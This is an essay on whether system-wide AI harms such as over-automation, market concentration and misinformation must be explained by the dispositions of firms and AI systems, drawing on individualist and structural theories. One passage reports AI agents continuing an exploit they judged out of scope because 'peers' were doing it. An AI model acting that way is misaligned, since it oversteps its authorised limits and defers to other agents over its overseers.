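# Do system-wide AI harms have to be explained by the dispositions of developers and AI agents?

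## What is to be explained, and what counts as a disposition

A system-wide harm from artificial intelligence (AI) belongs to a whole market, information supply or society, and nobody can locate it in one transaction or one system's output. Examples are a market that a handful of companies control and a public that no longer knows which sources to trust. Researchers disagree about what an explanation of such harms must include. Some hold that it must cover what the people, firms and AI systems involved tend to do and why. Others think facts about costs, competition and data flows can be enough. Still others think the answer depends on the harm.

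Job automation is a clear example. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model a sector in which identical firms each decide what share of their tasks to automate with AI. The firms have an ordinary motive, which is to cut costs. But laid-off workers are also customers, and when they spend less, every firm in the sector earns less. Suppose a worker costs 100 and AI does the same task for 30, so the firm saves 70. Suppose also that the worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost wage elsewhere, and that workers spend half their income on the sector's goods. The worker's income then falls by 70, and the sector loses 35 in sales. If ten firms share the market equally, the firm that automated loses 3.5 and its rivals lose the other 31.5.

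Each further task is harder to automate than the last, so a firm stops when automating another would no longer raise its profit. If s is the saving per task, ℓ the lost sales, N the number of firms and k the rate at which the difficulty rises, a firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. Firms that maximised their joint profit would count the whole loss and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. (Both formulas assume a share between 0 and 1.) The gap, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, is zero for a monopolist and widens as competitors enter. With the figures above and very many firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for the firms together. According to the model's profit equation, owners then earn exactly what they would have earned if nobody had automated, and workers are poorer.

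No firm sought that outcome. Foresight does not prevent it either, because the most profitable share is the same whatever a firm expects its rivals to do. This result comes from a deliberately simple model, in which wages are fixed and owners spend nothing in the sector. The paper later relaxes both assumptions, and a gap remains. It cites layoffs as a sign that firms are heading this way, including those at the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Such layoffs show that a firm is automating, or claims to be, but not that demand in the sector has fallen.

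### Sums and interactions

Harm can be widespread without being system-wide. ChatGPT once falsely connected a Norwegian man to child murder. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) regard this as a serious harm to an individual that may not be systemic if such cases remain exceptional. A million such cases would be far worse, but one could still examine each separately and add up the harms. The harm becomes system-wide when readers also stop trusting accurate sources. It then affects people who never saw a false answer, and even a complete list of false answers would leave it out.

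A harm is a mere sum if its total is what we would get by assessing each case as though the others had not happened. It comes from interaction if one agent's conduct changes what happens to another agent or which actions benefit that agent. In the layoff model, the lost wages are a sum, but the owners' lost gain is not, because each firm would have profited from automating if the others had not automated.

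Hacker and colleagues count collective harm of this second kind among their four criteria for systemic risk, along with scale, irreversibility and the complexity that lets failures cascade. For AI systems that act with some autonomy, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, trace the harm more precisely to exchanges where one agent's output becomes another's input. They argue that researchers who study only single agents, or only aggregate outcomes, will miss this mechanism.

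The line between the two is not always sharp. Smuha, in *Beyond the individual* (2021), argued that societal harm does not reduce to harm to individuals or groups. Yet the passages that *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) collects from her article often trace it to a practice being widespread, repeated or cumulative, which sounds closer to a sum of such harms. These claims could be reconciled if accumulation turns into interaction when people start to respond to it, for instance when courts begin to doubt genuine recordings because forgeries are common. Smuha also observes that societal harm tends to appear late, which makes its causes harder to establish.

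These interactions take place in a deployment ecosystem, which consists of the developers, models, users, suppliers and rules through which people build and use AI, and the costs, incentives and data flows that connect them. Everyone in it may be acting lawfully. National Board of Trade Sweden's *Collective Societal Risks* identifies the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems as a type of risk that EU rules leave out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller list of the actors: developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, deployers, providers of computing and data, governance bodies, users, and "affected stakeholders". The last group matters a good deal for system-wide harm because AI systems can harm people who never use them.

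Saeri and colleagues also asked 272 experts how bad these harms might be, in a Delphi study that ran from September to November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and read one another's reasons between rounds. The experts rated 24 risks over five years, first assuming that nobody takes new AI-specific precautions and then assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Three of the five risks they rated most severe are close to the harms at issue.

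| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5), no new precautions | Probability of catastrophe, no new precautions | Probability of catastrophe, pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads to unsafe releases) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | at least 5% |

Inequality and unemployment also stayed at 11 per cent with precautions in place. The study sets a fairly low bar for "catastrophe", which it defines as more than a million deaths, a loss above 100 billion dollars, or something comparably grave but intangible. Experts rated only risks within their own expertise, and some had volunteered through an open form. The study presents the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The ratings are decent evidence that specialists place these harms in the same class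 as weapons and cyberattacks (3.49), but much weaker evidence of how likely any of them is.

### Dispositions of people, firms and models

A disposition is a stable tendency of a person, firm or AI system to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Motives, values and trained habits all count as dispositions. An agent can have a disposition it never acts on, because the circumstances never arise, and a single act is poor evidence of a disposition.

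Dispositions are familiar in people. For example, one manager will not approve a product before she has seen the test results, and another will if a rival is about to launch. A firm's dispositions lie partly in its staff and partly in its pay schemes, approval procedures and ownership, which may outlast everyone who works there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* includes the beliefs and desires that people ascribe to groups, such as a government's desire to stay in power, among the usual examples of social phenomena. On that classification, an explanation based on what a company wants is not yet an explanation in terms of individuals, a difficulty the AI debate tends to overlook. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas go no further than what companies want, as economists commonly do.

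An AI model has a disposition if, given one kind of input, it produces a particular kind of output at a certain rate, and continues to do so when the wording varies. This doesn't imply that the model feels or wants anything, just as calling a glass fragile doesn't imply that the glass does. Regulators already use the notion. According to Hacker and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, guidance from July 2025 that providers may choose to sign, covers "model propensities" and includes hallucination, the output of false or misleading statements, among the items that providers must evaluate. They cite a 2024 study by Chelli and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 40 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 29 per cent for GPT-4. Both models are old now, but the study shows that researchers can measure a disposition by counting outputs, without any theory of machine minds.

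The circumstances in the definition have to include other agents. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, recounts an episode from the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. One agent wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and "peers" were "doing it", and concluded that it should continue. An agent's stated reasons may not be its actual reasons. If they were in this case, the relevant disposition was a tendency to go along with the group, which a test of that agent alone could easily have missed.

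Großmann also warns against inferring dispositions from outcomes. A system can cause harm by accident or through effects outside the model even when it does what its developer intended, and a system with bad tendencies may never harm anyone. Anyone who takes the harm as proof of a bad disposition can explain every failure that way and can never be shown wrong. Evidence for the disposition has to come from elsewhere, such as tests run before the harm or conduct in other settings.

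### Individuals and their psychology

Whether an explanation must mention individuals is a separate question from whether it must mention their psychology. Methodological individualists, who hold that one explains a social outcome only by showing how it results from individuals' actions and their reasons, tend to answer yes to both, but one can answer yes to the first and no to the second. "The rise in unemployment led to more crime" mentions no individuals, while "These people lost their jobs, grew frustrated and began to steal" mentions individuals and their states of mind. Game-theoretic explanations fall between these two. They specify the players, the options open to each and the payoff from each combination of choices, but assume only that every player prefers a higher payoff. The layoff model, for example, includes N firms and assumes only that each is motivated to maximise profit.

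Individualist explanations can also differ in the psychology they assume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some rest on models of rational choice and others on accounts in which people act largely from habit. Firms that copied whichever competitor was most profitable might end up over-automating too, without anyone having calculated anything.

Even a thin assumption about actors, such as that they pursue profit, is an assumption about their dispositions. Common definitions of systemic risk make this easy to overlook. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe systemic risks as emergent threats that no single actor intended and that do not require any single AI system to behave badly. *Institutional AI* (2026), a governance framework for groups of AI agents, likewise holds that a collective can degrade without a malfunction in any component. Both claims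 exclude malice and defects as necessary causes, but they do not exclude other dispositions.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines structural risks more strictly, as harms from multi-agent dynamics that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. The word "one" matters because changing every agent might still prevent the harm. In the layoff model, excess automation would hardly change if one firm in a hundred took its rivals' losses into account, but it would disappear if all hundred did. A harm can therefore depend on a disposition that agents share even when changing any single agent's disposition would not prevent it.

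### Four grades of information

How much an explanation has to state about dispositions is therefore a matter of degree, and it helps to separate four grades.

- An explanation may need the dispositions of particular agents. Hacker and colleagues discuss the sexualised images of people, made without their consent, that the AI model Grok produced at scale on the platform X. To explain why this happened there, one has to know how that model responded to such requests and what safeguards its operator had in place.
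- It may need only the distribution of dispositions in the population. When financial institutions use models trained on similar data, many may sell at the same moment and deepen a fall in prices. The share of the market that would sell on a given signal matters, and the names of the sellers do not.
- It may need only a minimal assumption that anyone in the role would meet. The layoff model is of this grade: whoever runs the firms, they prefer more profit to less.
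- It may need no information about dispositions. If AI used more electricity this year than last, the amount of computation and the energy per unit of computation account for the rise, whoever ran the computations and for whatever reason.

The grade applies to a question about a harm, and a different question about the same harm may call for a different grade. The aims of firms and users become relevant again if the question is why the amount of computation rose. The outlook of Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, is relevant to why Block cut so many jobs when a competitor did not, although it does not help explain why a whole sector over-automates. The facts can also require a grade higher up the list. If a good number of firms kept their staff out of loyalty, the assumption that everyone simply pursues profit would be false, and one would need to know how many such firms there were. Much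 of the disagreement between individualists and those who favour structural explanation (explanation by constraints, incentives, roles and relations) is about whether an explanation of the last grade is ever complete or only postpones the question of who did what.

### Explaining, predicting, preventing, blaming

Prediction can require less than explanation. If layoffs had regularly preceded falls in sales, an analyst could forecast the next fall without knowing why the two go together. Prevention has different requirements from either. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that, in their model, a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes rivals (31.5 in the ten-firm example) would reduce automation to the level that is best for the firms jointly. They find that a universal basic income would raise living standards in the model but leave the incentive to automate unchanged. An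 official could set the tax without knowing any firm's motives beyond profit. A remedy need not even act on the cause of a harm, as when sprinklers put out a fire.

Blame depends on what an agent could have known. Großmann compares this to negligence law, in which courts judge an action by what was knowable beforehand. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later severely damaged society, someone who judged only by results would have to call that system misaligned, even though its action was reasonable at the time.

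The Delphi study shows how easily blame and causation are confused. For nearly all 24 risks, the experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and they gave governance bodies similar scores. But Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and they acknowledge that they did not ask separately who could act, who should act, and whose action would be pivotal. A developer may have scored highly because it is well placed to prevent a harm, whether or not its dispositions helped cause it.

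## The case that explanations must reach individual agents

Methodological individualists hold that a complete explanation of a social outcome must include information about individuals' dispositions. Figures on costs or computing power may be accurate and useful, but on this view we do not know why a market concentrated until we know what the people involved were doing and why it made sense to them. The best versions of this position require less than critics often assume.

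### Actions and reasons

The sociologist Max Weber set out the doctrine in *Economy and Society* (1922). He did not object to speaking of states and companies as though they had plans of their own, but he held that sociologists must treat them as the product of what individual people do, because only individuals act. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, Joseph Heath illustrates what Weber meant by action. Coughing is mere behaviour, while apologising afterwards is an action, because the person who apologises has a reason that others can grasp. A market share cannot be understood in that way, so anyone who wants to understand a large social outcome has to understand the actions behind it.

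This does not commit Weber to biography. A historian can ask what a particular person was thinking, but for the generalisations a sociologist wants, Weber asked for a model of the agent. The model describes what a rational person would do in a given position, and emotion and other irrational influences count as departures from it. To explain why AI companies release products before they have finished testing them, a follower of Weber would need an account of what a sensible chief executive would do on learning that a competitor planned to launch next month. A minimal assumption about anyone in the role can be enough, as the profit motive is in the layoff model.

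The economist Friedrich Hayek applied the idea to outcomes that nobody intends, such as the formation of a path through a wood. The first walker takes the easiest route and treads down a little undergrowth, which makes that route slightly easier for the next walker, who has the same reason to take it. After enough walkers, there is a path. A map of the path would not show how it formed. To explain that, we have to know that each walker was looking for an easy way through. Hayek thought such knowledge also explains why people persist in doing things whose results they never intended. Something similar may happen when programmers choose an AI model because others have already written guides and tools for it, and then add their own.

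Hayek also warned that people who reason about aggregates forget that hardly anyone responds to them. A shopkeeper responds to what her supplier charges this week rather than to the inflation rate. Likewise, the founder of an AI start-up responds to the price a cloud provider quotes her, not to how concentrated the market is. If a statistician found that wheat prices moved with the date of the first frost, Hayek would have said that we would not understand the pattern until we knew that an early frost reduces the harvest, so that sellers compete less on price and buyers compete more.

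### Half-way and rock-bottom explanations

In the 1950s the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, a former student of Karl Popper, gave the debate two of its standard terms. A "half-way" explanation accounts for one large-scale phenomenon by another, such as inflation by full employment. Watkins considered such explanations unfinished rather than false. A "rock-bottom" explanation deduces the phenomenon from statements about individuals' dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations with one another. Watkins allows these individuals to remain anonymous and to have only typical dispositions, in a passage that Lukes (1968) quotes at length in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*.

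Watkins at first argued that explanations must reach individuals because people create everything social. Prices, for instance, exist only because people charge them. But the best explanation of a thing need not be in terms of what it consists of. Van Bouwel, in *Dimensions of the Methodological Individualism/Holism Debate*, calls the inference from composition to explanation the "ontological fallacy" and notes that Watkins himself soon stopped making it. An individualist needs another reason, which could be Weber's point about understanding or evidence that people go wrong when they leave individuals out of their explanations.

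She also has to say what counts as a fact about an individual. Lukes ranks such facts from the least social, such as brain states, to the most social, such as cashing a cheque, which presupposes banks. If individualists exclude the more social facts, they reject most of the explanations that sociologists and everyone else give. If they include them, they face Lukes's question of why we should have to talk about the bank teller but not the bank. AI raises the same difficulty, since nobody can be a "deployer" without suppliers, contracts and customers.

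Most individualists accept facts about social structure in explanations. In *Methodological Individualism and Methodological Localism*, a published discussion with the philosopher Daniel Little, Nathalie Bulle and Francesco Di Iorio say that no individualist has ever produced an empirical explanation free of references to social structure. Ylikoski (2017), in *Methodological Individualism*, concludes that individualists' real concern is agency. They accept explanations that refer to laws and markets, as long as those explanations include people's actions and don't attribute goals to a nation or a class. This version of individualism is much easier to defend, but Ylikoski finds it hard to distinguish from the views of moderate opponents. The remaining disagreement is over whether an explanation may leave out what agents do.

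### Purposes that nobody has

A functional explanation accounts for something by what it does for somebody, as in "The public stays confused because confusion suits the AI industry." In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), Jon Elster, a social theorist sympathetic to Marx, attacked Marxist explanations of this kind for positing a purpose without anyone who has it. Even if confusion suits the industry, that doesn't show who creates it or what keeps it going.

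The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that a defender of functional explanation can fill the gap. Someone may bring a thing about deliberately because of its benefits. Or firms that happen to behave profitably may survive while others close, so that the behaviour spreads by selection even if nobody knows why it is profitable. If Cohen is right, some functional explanations are only unfinished, in Watkins's sense.

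His reply also separates two things that individualists tend to demand together, a mechanism and reasons. Selection provides a mechanism, which should satisfy anyone who wanted to know how a benefit could produce the behaviour that causes it, but it would not satisfy Weber because it doesn't provide reasons. Hayek himself relied on evolutionary explanations in his later work, which Heath reads as a tacit retreat from individualism.

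Elster's better argument was about collective action. Marxists had claimed that capitalists keep a "reserve army" of unemployed people to hold wages down. Even if employers as a group would gain from this, that shared interest gives no individual employer a reason to stop hiring. A firm does better by hiring whenever an extra worker brings in more than she costs, because it keeps that profit, while most of the benefit of low wages goes to its rivals.

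The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that each member of a large group would gain from a common effort, but would gain more by letting the others make it. Two people are enough to create the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet if both defect, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

It is a mistake to treat an industry's interest as though it were each member's motive. In the layoff model, companies that use AI can destroy their own customers' purchasing power, even though this hurts them all, because each firm loses only a fraction of the sales that its automation costs the sector. Similarly, established AI developers may join forces to keep newcomers out, but we would have to know why any one developer would pay for the lobbying when its rivals would benefit too. To explain such cases, we need to know what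 each firm stands to gain or lose, but hardly anything about its values.

### From training costs to a concentrated market

The best-known picture of an individualist explanation is a 1986 diagram by the sociologist James Coleman, which others call "Coleman's boat". One arrow runs along the top, directly from a social condition to a social outcome. The individualist's route runs from the social condition down to individuals' situations, across to their actions, and up to the outcome. Coleman's example was Weber's thesis that Protestant doctrine shaped people's values, those values changed their economic behaviour, and their combined behaviour produced capitalism. Accounts of this kind are called the microfoundations of a claim about society.

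The claim that the market for AI models concentrated because training costs rose can be broken into three steps. The first goes down from the market to each company, which must now raise more money to train a competitive model or pay to use someone else's. The second stays at the company level, where companies that expect to lose money stop training their own models. The third goes back up to the market, which has fewer developers because of those decisions.

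An invented example shows what the middle step adds. Suppose developers equally share 12 billion dollars a year in earnings before training costs, and each spends 1 billion a year on training. Up to twelve developers can cover their costs. If training rises to 3 billion each, only four can. Besides costs and revenue, this calculation relies on an unstated rule about behaviour, namely that companies leave if they would lose money by staying.

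Now suppose that every developer's owners would accept a loss of up to 1 billion a year, because they are ambitious or expect large profits later. Six developers can then remain, each earning 2 billion and spending 3 billion. The costs are the same, but the market has 50% more firms. If the companies were willing to train one model together, all twelve might survive by selling it.

The middle step also affects which remedies would work. If companies left because they could not borrow enough, public loans might bring them back, but loans would do much less if companies left because they expected the leading developers to undercut any newcomer. The statistical link between training costs and market concentration could be the same in both cases.

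Coleman considered the upward step the most elusive. When eight companies stop training models, their customers may spread out among the remaining four or all move to the most popular one. Four developers remain either way, but the market is far more concentrated in the second case. To predict which will happen, we need to know how customers choose and how much they copy one another.

Advocates of microfoundations disagree about how much detail about individuals an explanation must include. According to Van Bouwel, the sociologists Peter Hedström and Richard Swedberg require every explanation in social science to refer explicitly to individuals' actions. Little once held that a social-level claim explains nothing if its individual-level mechanisms are entirely unknown. He has since relaxed this demand, and he does not regard his position as methodological individualism. In his discussion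 with Bulle and Di Iorio, he says a researcher must be confident that microfoundations exist but need not supply them. Similarly, he says, an engineer can explain why a bridge collapsed from the properties of the steel without deriving those properties from fundamental physics.

On Little's present view, the claim about training costs could stand without its middle step if we had good reason to be confident that microfoundations for it exist. But we have much less experience with AI developers facing multi-billion-dollar training bills than with steel under load. Several accounts of how these developers would behave are plausible, and they lead to different markets, so being sure that some microfoundations exist does little to help us predict which market will result.

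### When a policy changes the pattern

The best practical argument for individualism comes from economics. In the 1960s many economists believed that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation, because the two had tended to move in opposite directions. But the pattern held partly because workers and employers did not expect the higher inflation. Once they did, workers asked for higher wages in advance, employers gained nothing by hiring more of them, and unemployment went back up while inflation stayed high.

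In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas turned this into a general warning, now known as the Lucas critique. The numbers in a statistical model of the economy reflect how people make decisions under the policies they expect. If the policy changes, people may decide differently, and the old numbers may no longer apply. To forecast the effects of a new policy, an economist therefore needs a model of what people want and what constrains them. Two years earlier, in his Nobel lecture, Hayek had made a related criticism of the belief that a government could permanently guarantee full employment by keeping total spending high enough. Watkins also used inflation and employment as his example of a half-way explanation, and the episode is good evidence that stopping half-way can do harm.

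A regulator of AI could make the same mistake. Suppose officials notice that there are more developers when training is cheap, and decide to give each developer a 2 billion dollar subsidy. In the example above, this should reduce the cost of staying in the market from 3 billion to 1 billion and make room for twelve companies. But if developers compete by having the most capable model, each may put the money into a larger training run. If a competitive model then costs 5 billion, each developer still pays 3 billion after the subsidy, and there is still room for only four. The officials could not have learned this from the old pattern, because it came from a time when nobody expected a subsidy.

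Lucas's critique shows only that a pattern may break when policy changes. If people have no reason or no way to respond to a policy, the pattern may well survive. Facts about individuals are also not always more stable than facts about aggregates. A new liability law might change which risks managers find acceptable, as well as what those risks cost. AI systems are an especially clear case, because a developer can retrain a model as soon as a rule takes effect, and a rate of false answers measured beforehand would then be a poor guide to the model's behavior. Lucas's argument supports using facts that stay fixed when the policy changes. Dispositions often do, but researchers need to check this in each case.

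### Why stop at persons?

Anyone who insists on explaining wholes by their parts faces the question of why explanation should stop at people, who have parts too. According to the objection described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on holism, the reasoning for explaining societies by individuals also supports explaining individuals by their biology, then by chemistry, and eventually by physics. A neuroscientist could call the individualist's explanations half-way for the same reason that the individualist calls explanations in terms of markets half-way.

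Heath gives a case where an explanation that stops at people's reasons seems incomplete. Step-parents are much more likely than biological parents to kill very young children in their care. Almost everyone who looks after small children has felt the anger involved, so that anger cannot explain the difference. An explanation still has to show why step-parents restrain it less often. Heath suggests that the cause may be involuntary responses to a child's appearance, which people cannot put into words and which may have an evolutionary explanation.

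An AI model may tend to invent facts because of the text it learned from and the answers its developer rewarded. The developer may have rewarded confident answers because users preferred them, and may have cared about users' preferences because of its competitors. So a regress that goes from the market down to the model's dispositions can lead back to the market. The dispositions are still relevant, but they are not the most basic explanation.

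Watkins thought that human dispositions were a "natural stopping-place" for social science because everybody recognises them from everyday life, though psychologists could go further. Ylikoski answers that an explanation requires only that its premises be true, and that explaining those premises is a separate task. If so, there is no regress of explanations to stop, but the individualist also loses a reason for thinking that explanations in terms of markets are incomplete. Nobody knows from personal experience what it is to have a language model's dispositions, so on Watkins's reasoning an explanation should continue past the model to the people who trained, sold and used it.

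Elster's argument about collective action suggests a better reply. What is good for an industry may be bad for each firm in it, so we make mistakes when we explain the industry's behavior without considering its firms. A person's neurons do not compete for profit, and ignoring them when we explain the person's behavior rarely leads to such mistakes. The individualist can then say that we should stop looking at smaller parts when doing so would no longer change the answer.

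This rule often allows her to stop at firms. Elster himself accepted references to firms as harmless shorthand, or as a second-best when data are lacking. The shorthand stops being harmless when, say, a company's managers want to release a model that its owners would hold back. Likewise, a model's measured tendencies may be enough to predict next month's errors, but not to predict what happens after its developer retrains it. But if the right stopping point depends on the question, as this reply implies, it may sometimes lie above individuals altogether.

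Heath uses the example of crime to test that possibility. Violent crime in the United States fell steeply during the 1990s, and researchers proposed many causes, including more police, harsher sentences, the declining popularity of crack cocaine and a fall in the number of young men. New York and San Francisco took very different approaches to policing and saw similar declines, which counts against policing strategy as the main cause. Heath asks us to imagine that the fall in the number of young men explained the whole decline. It would then not matter what any criminal had been thinking, because a certain percentage of young men commit violent crimes and there were fewer young men. The criminals' motives might be so varied that no general model of the criminal would fit them.

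Heath adds that even where such a model exists, researchers may have inferred it from the statistics. If crime fell whenever punishment became more severe or more likely, they would conclude that criminals weigh costs and benefits. Using that conclusion to explain the same statistics would add little.

An individualist can answer that the percentage of young men who commit crimes is a fact about dispositions. Watkins allowed individuals to be anonymous, so the demographic explanation is closer to a rock-bottom explanation than it looks. This is fair, but the explanation leaves out people's motives, which were Weber's reason for caring about individuals. Models inferred from statistics can still be useful. If criminals do weigh risks and rewards, we can estimate how they would respond to a penalty that no court has yet imposed, which we could not do from a correlation alone.

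The individualist can also ask whether the percentage of young people who commit crimes stayed the same. If a shortage of young workers pushed up wages, crime might have become less attractive to those who remained, and the population figures would then explain only part of the decline. Heath's example assumes that the percentage was constant, but a researcher would have to show it. Similarly, if false statements increase because people ask chatbots more questions, a steady error rate would explain the increase without any theory of why chatbots err. But a researcher would have to show that the rate was steady, since new users may ask harder questions, or developers may change how readily a chatbot admits that it doesn't know.

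## The case that structure can explain on its own

Those who favour structural explanation accept that people and firms usually act for reasons, but deny that every explanation of a social outcome must include those reasons. They argue that people's positions sometimes leave them so little choice that almost anyone in the same positions would have produced the same outcome. In those cases, they argue, describing what the actual people were thinking adds nothing to the explanation.

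### One A in a class of fifty

In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel imagined a teacher who announces in advance that the class will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A because her exam is the best. Writing an original and thoughtful exam would not have been enough, since if ten students had done that, nine of them would still have got a B or a C. The teacher's rule, rather than anything about the fifty students or their exams, explains why there was only one A.

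Garfinkel saw an explanation as an answer to a question, and a question as a choice among alternatives. If each student could get any of the three grades, there would be 3⁵⁰ possible results for the class, but the teacher's rule allows only about one in 227 million of them. Someone who explained the single A by going through the students one at a time (this one was ill, that one went to a party) would put a lot of effort into excluding results that the rule had already made impossible.

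*What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger 2015) builds on this example to ask when a whole can explain what happens to its parts. Suppose Haslanger throws her dog a ball with a treat inside, and the ball rolls down a hill into a gully. The treat is in the gully because the ball is, and it would have ended up there even if it had been a different flavour or she had thrown the ball a little higher. If she had thrown a handful of loose treats instead, the fact that one of them belonged to the handful would explain almost nothing about where it landed. The parts of a structure have to constrain one another, as the grades do, since Bob cannot have the A if Mary has it. A million unconnected false answers from a chatbot are more like the loose treats. Structural explanation is therefore most promising where a harm comes from interaction among the parts.

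Structural explanation also works better for patterns than for single cases. In a 2012 lecture, *Social Explanation and Social Structure*, Haslanger uses the Galton board, on which balls fall through rows of pins and bounce left or right at each one. Chance determines where a particular ball lands, but the board explains why few balls land at the ends. With ten rows, only one of the 1,024 possible paths leads to the far left, while 252 lead to the middle. Likewise, we may need to know about a founder's talent to explain why her company is one of the four AI developers left in a market, but not to explain why there is room for only four.

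An individualist will point out that the teacher chose the rule. Haslanger agrees that we can also ask why a structure exists, and the answer may well involve somebody's dispositions. But that is a separate question, and the answer to the original one doesn't depend on it.

### Lisa's job

Haslanger's main social example, taken from work by Susan Moller Okin and Ann Cudd, is a couple named Larry and Lisa. They are equally talented and have no prejudices about who should do what at home. They have a baby and cannot afford decent childcare, and women in their community earn on average 75 per cent of what men earn. If Larry can expect 40,000 dollars a year and Lisa 30,000 (the figures are invented), the family loses 10,000 dollars less if she stays at home, so she quits. Employers notice that women often leave, and they become reluctant to hire women for demanding, well-paid jobs. Women's pay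 stays low, and the next couple faces the same calculation.

Lisa quit because she wanted what was best for her family, but Larry wanted the same thing, so her motive does not explain why she quit and he didn't. Haslanger borrows a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who asked why a man called Clyde stood up when the Queen entered. The triggering cause was her entrance, which explains why he stood at that moment. The structuring cause was the etiquette required of the Queen's subjects, which explains why he stood rather than clapping or staying in his seat. Lisa's decision triggered her resignation, but the wage gap and the lack of childcare left her with hardly any other option. A woman in her position with a quite different upbringing and personality would probably have made the same choice.

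Individualists object that etiquette and wage gaps can affect people only through their minds, since Clyde had to know the rule and Lisa had to know what she could earn. Haslanger replies that structures also determine what is available. Even if she wants to cook idli, a South Indian steamed cake, she can't do it where nobody sells idli steamers. A start-up that cannot get chips is in the same position. The objection does seem right about Clyde, because a subject who had never heard of the rule might have stayed in his seat. The explanation therefore has to include Clyde's knowledge of the rule, but nothing else about him.

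### Others would have done it

Jackson and Pettit's *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (1992) argues against the assumption that more detail always makes an explanation better. They quote Elster's claim that "a more detailed explanation is also an end in itself". Their counterexample is a rise in unemployment that leads to a rise in crime. From a complete list of the new thieves, we would learn who caused the rise in crime, but not what would have happened if those people had kept their jobs. We learn that from the structural explanation, that unemployment rose, because it implies that other people would have been out of work and some of them would have stolen instead.

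In another paper from the same year, which the survey article *Social structural explanation* discusses, they compare this to a sealed flask of water that cracks when someone heats it. Particular molecules broke the glass, but if they had missed, others would have broken it. Jackson and Pettit say that the boiling water "programs for" the crack, meaning that it makes it more or less certain that some molecules or other will do the job. (List and Spiekermann later gave a more exact account of when a social cause is robust in this way.)

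The argument shows that we can explain a harm without identifying who acted, but not that we can ignore what people are like. Suppose 10,000 people lose their jobs and 200 of them begin to steal. If 10,000 similar people had lost their jobs instead, about 200 of them would have begun to steal too. In a town where nearly everyone had savings or relatives to fall back on, the same rise in unemployment might produce only a few thieves. People may not be interchangeable in the way water molecules are, so the claim that others would have acted in their place needs evidence, such as a comparison of several towns.

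Critics also say that the value of each kind of information depends on what people want it for. A defence lawyer wants to know why her client stole, while a finance minister wants to know whether unemployment will increase theft. Jackson and Pettit can accept this, since they want to allow both kinds of explanation.

Some questions seem to need only a structural answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on holism gives Van Bouwel's example of why the French Revolution broke out in 1789 and not in 1750. By 1789 the French state was economically weak, because it had spent heavily on the American War of Independence and faced growing competition from England. Van Bouwel thinks an account of how this weakness changed people's beliefs and actions would not improve the answer. But it would if the French had also become much more willing to revolt during those forty years for unrelated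 reasons.

### Situations with a single exit

One way structure can make psychology unnecessary to an explanation is by leaving people only one viable option. In "Situational Determinism in Economics" (1972), the philosopher of economics Spiro Latsis described some situations as having a "single exit". If a cinema on fire has one door, we can predict where the audience will go without knowing anything about their characters. Latsis thought economists treat firms under perfect competition this way. Suppose thousands of farms sell identical wheat at 10 dollars a sack, and the cheapest way to grow it costs 10 dollars a sack. A farmer who charges 11 dollars sells nothing, and one who uses a costlier method loses money on every sack. A farmer must therefore use the cheapest method and charge 10 dollars, or close, whether she farms out of greed or love of the land.

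Latsis contrasted this with markets that have only a few sellers, where each seller has several exits. It might cut prices, collude with its rivals or spend more on research, and its best choice may depend on how it expects the others to react. To predict what it will do, we have to know something about how its managers think. This is a problem for a structural explanation of AI markets, because if competition drives out all but four developers, those four have more freedom than the twelve had, and their dispositions matter more.

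Even when there are only a few firms, each may have only one option. In the layoff model, this is true with as few as two firms, but only if each is determined to maximise profit. A firm that automated a little less would earn slightly less and could stay in business.

The political theorists Debra Satz and John Ferejohn used this kind of reasoning in 1994 to reinterpret rational-choice theory, which explains behaviour by assuming that people choose whatever best serves their preferences. As psychology, the theory seems poor, since people often settle for what is good enough and sometimes have inconsistent preferences. But Satz and Ferejohn thought it works best "where human choice is severely constrained", as Protevi (2016) explains in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*. It predicts the behaviour of firms and political parties much better than that of voters. A firm that ignores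 its profits may close, and a party that ignores public opinion may lose office. A voter who chooses a candidate on a whim loses almost nothing, because one vote hardly ever decides an election.

On this account we can work out an agent's interests from its position, without asking what it wants. Satz and Ferejohn also cite James Scott's work on peasants who live close to starvation. These peasants avoid risk because one bad harvest could kill them, and we don't need a theory of peasant character to see why. The theory requires only that people behave as if they were maximising something, though they may really be following habit, advice or religion.

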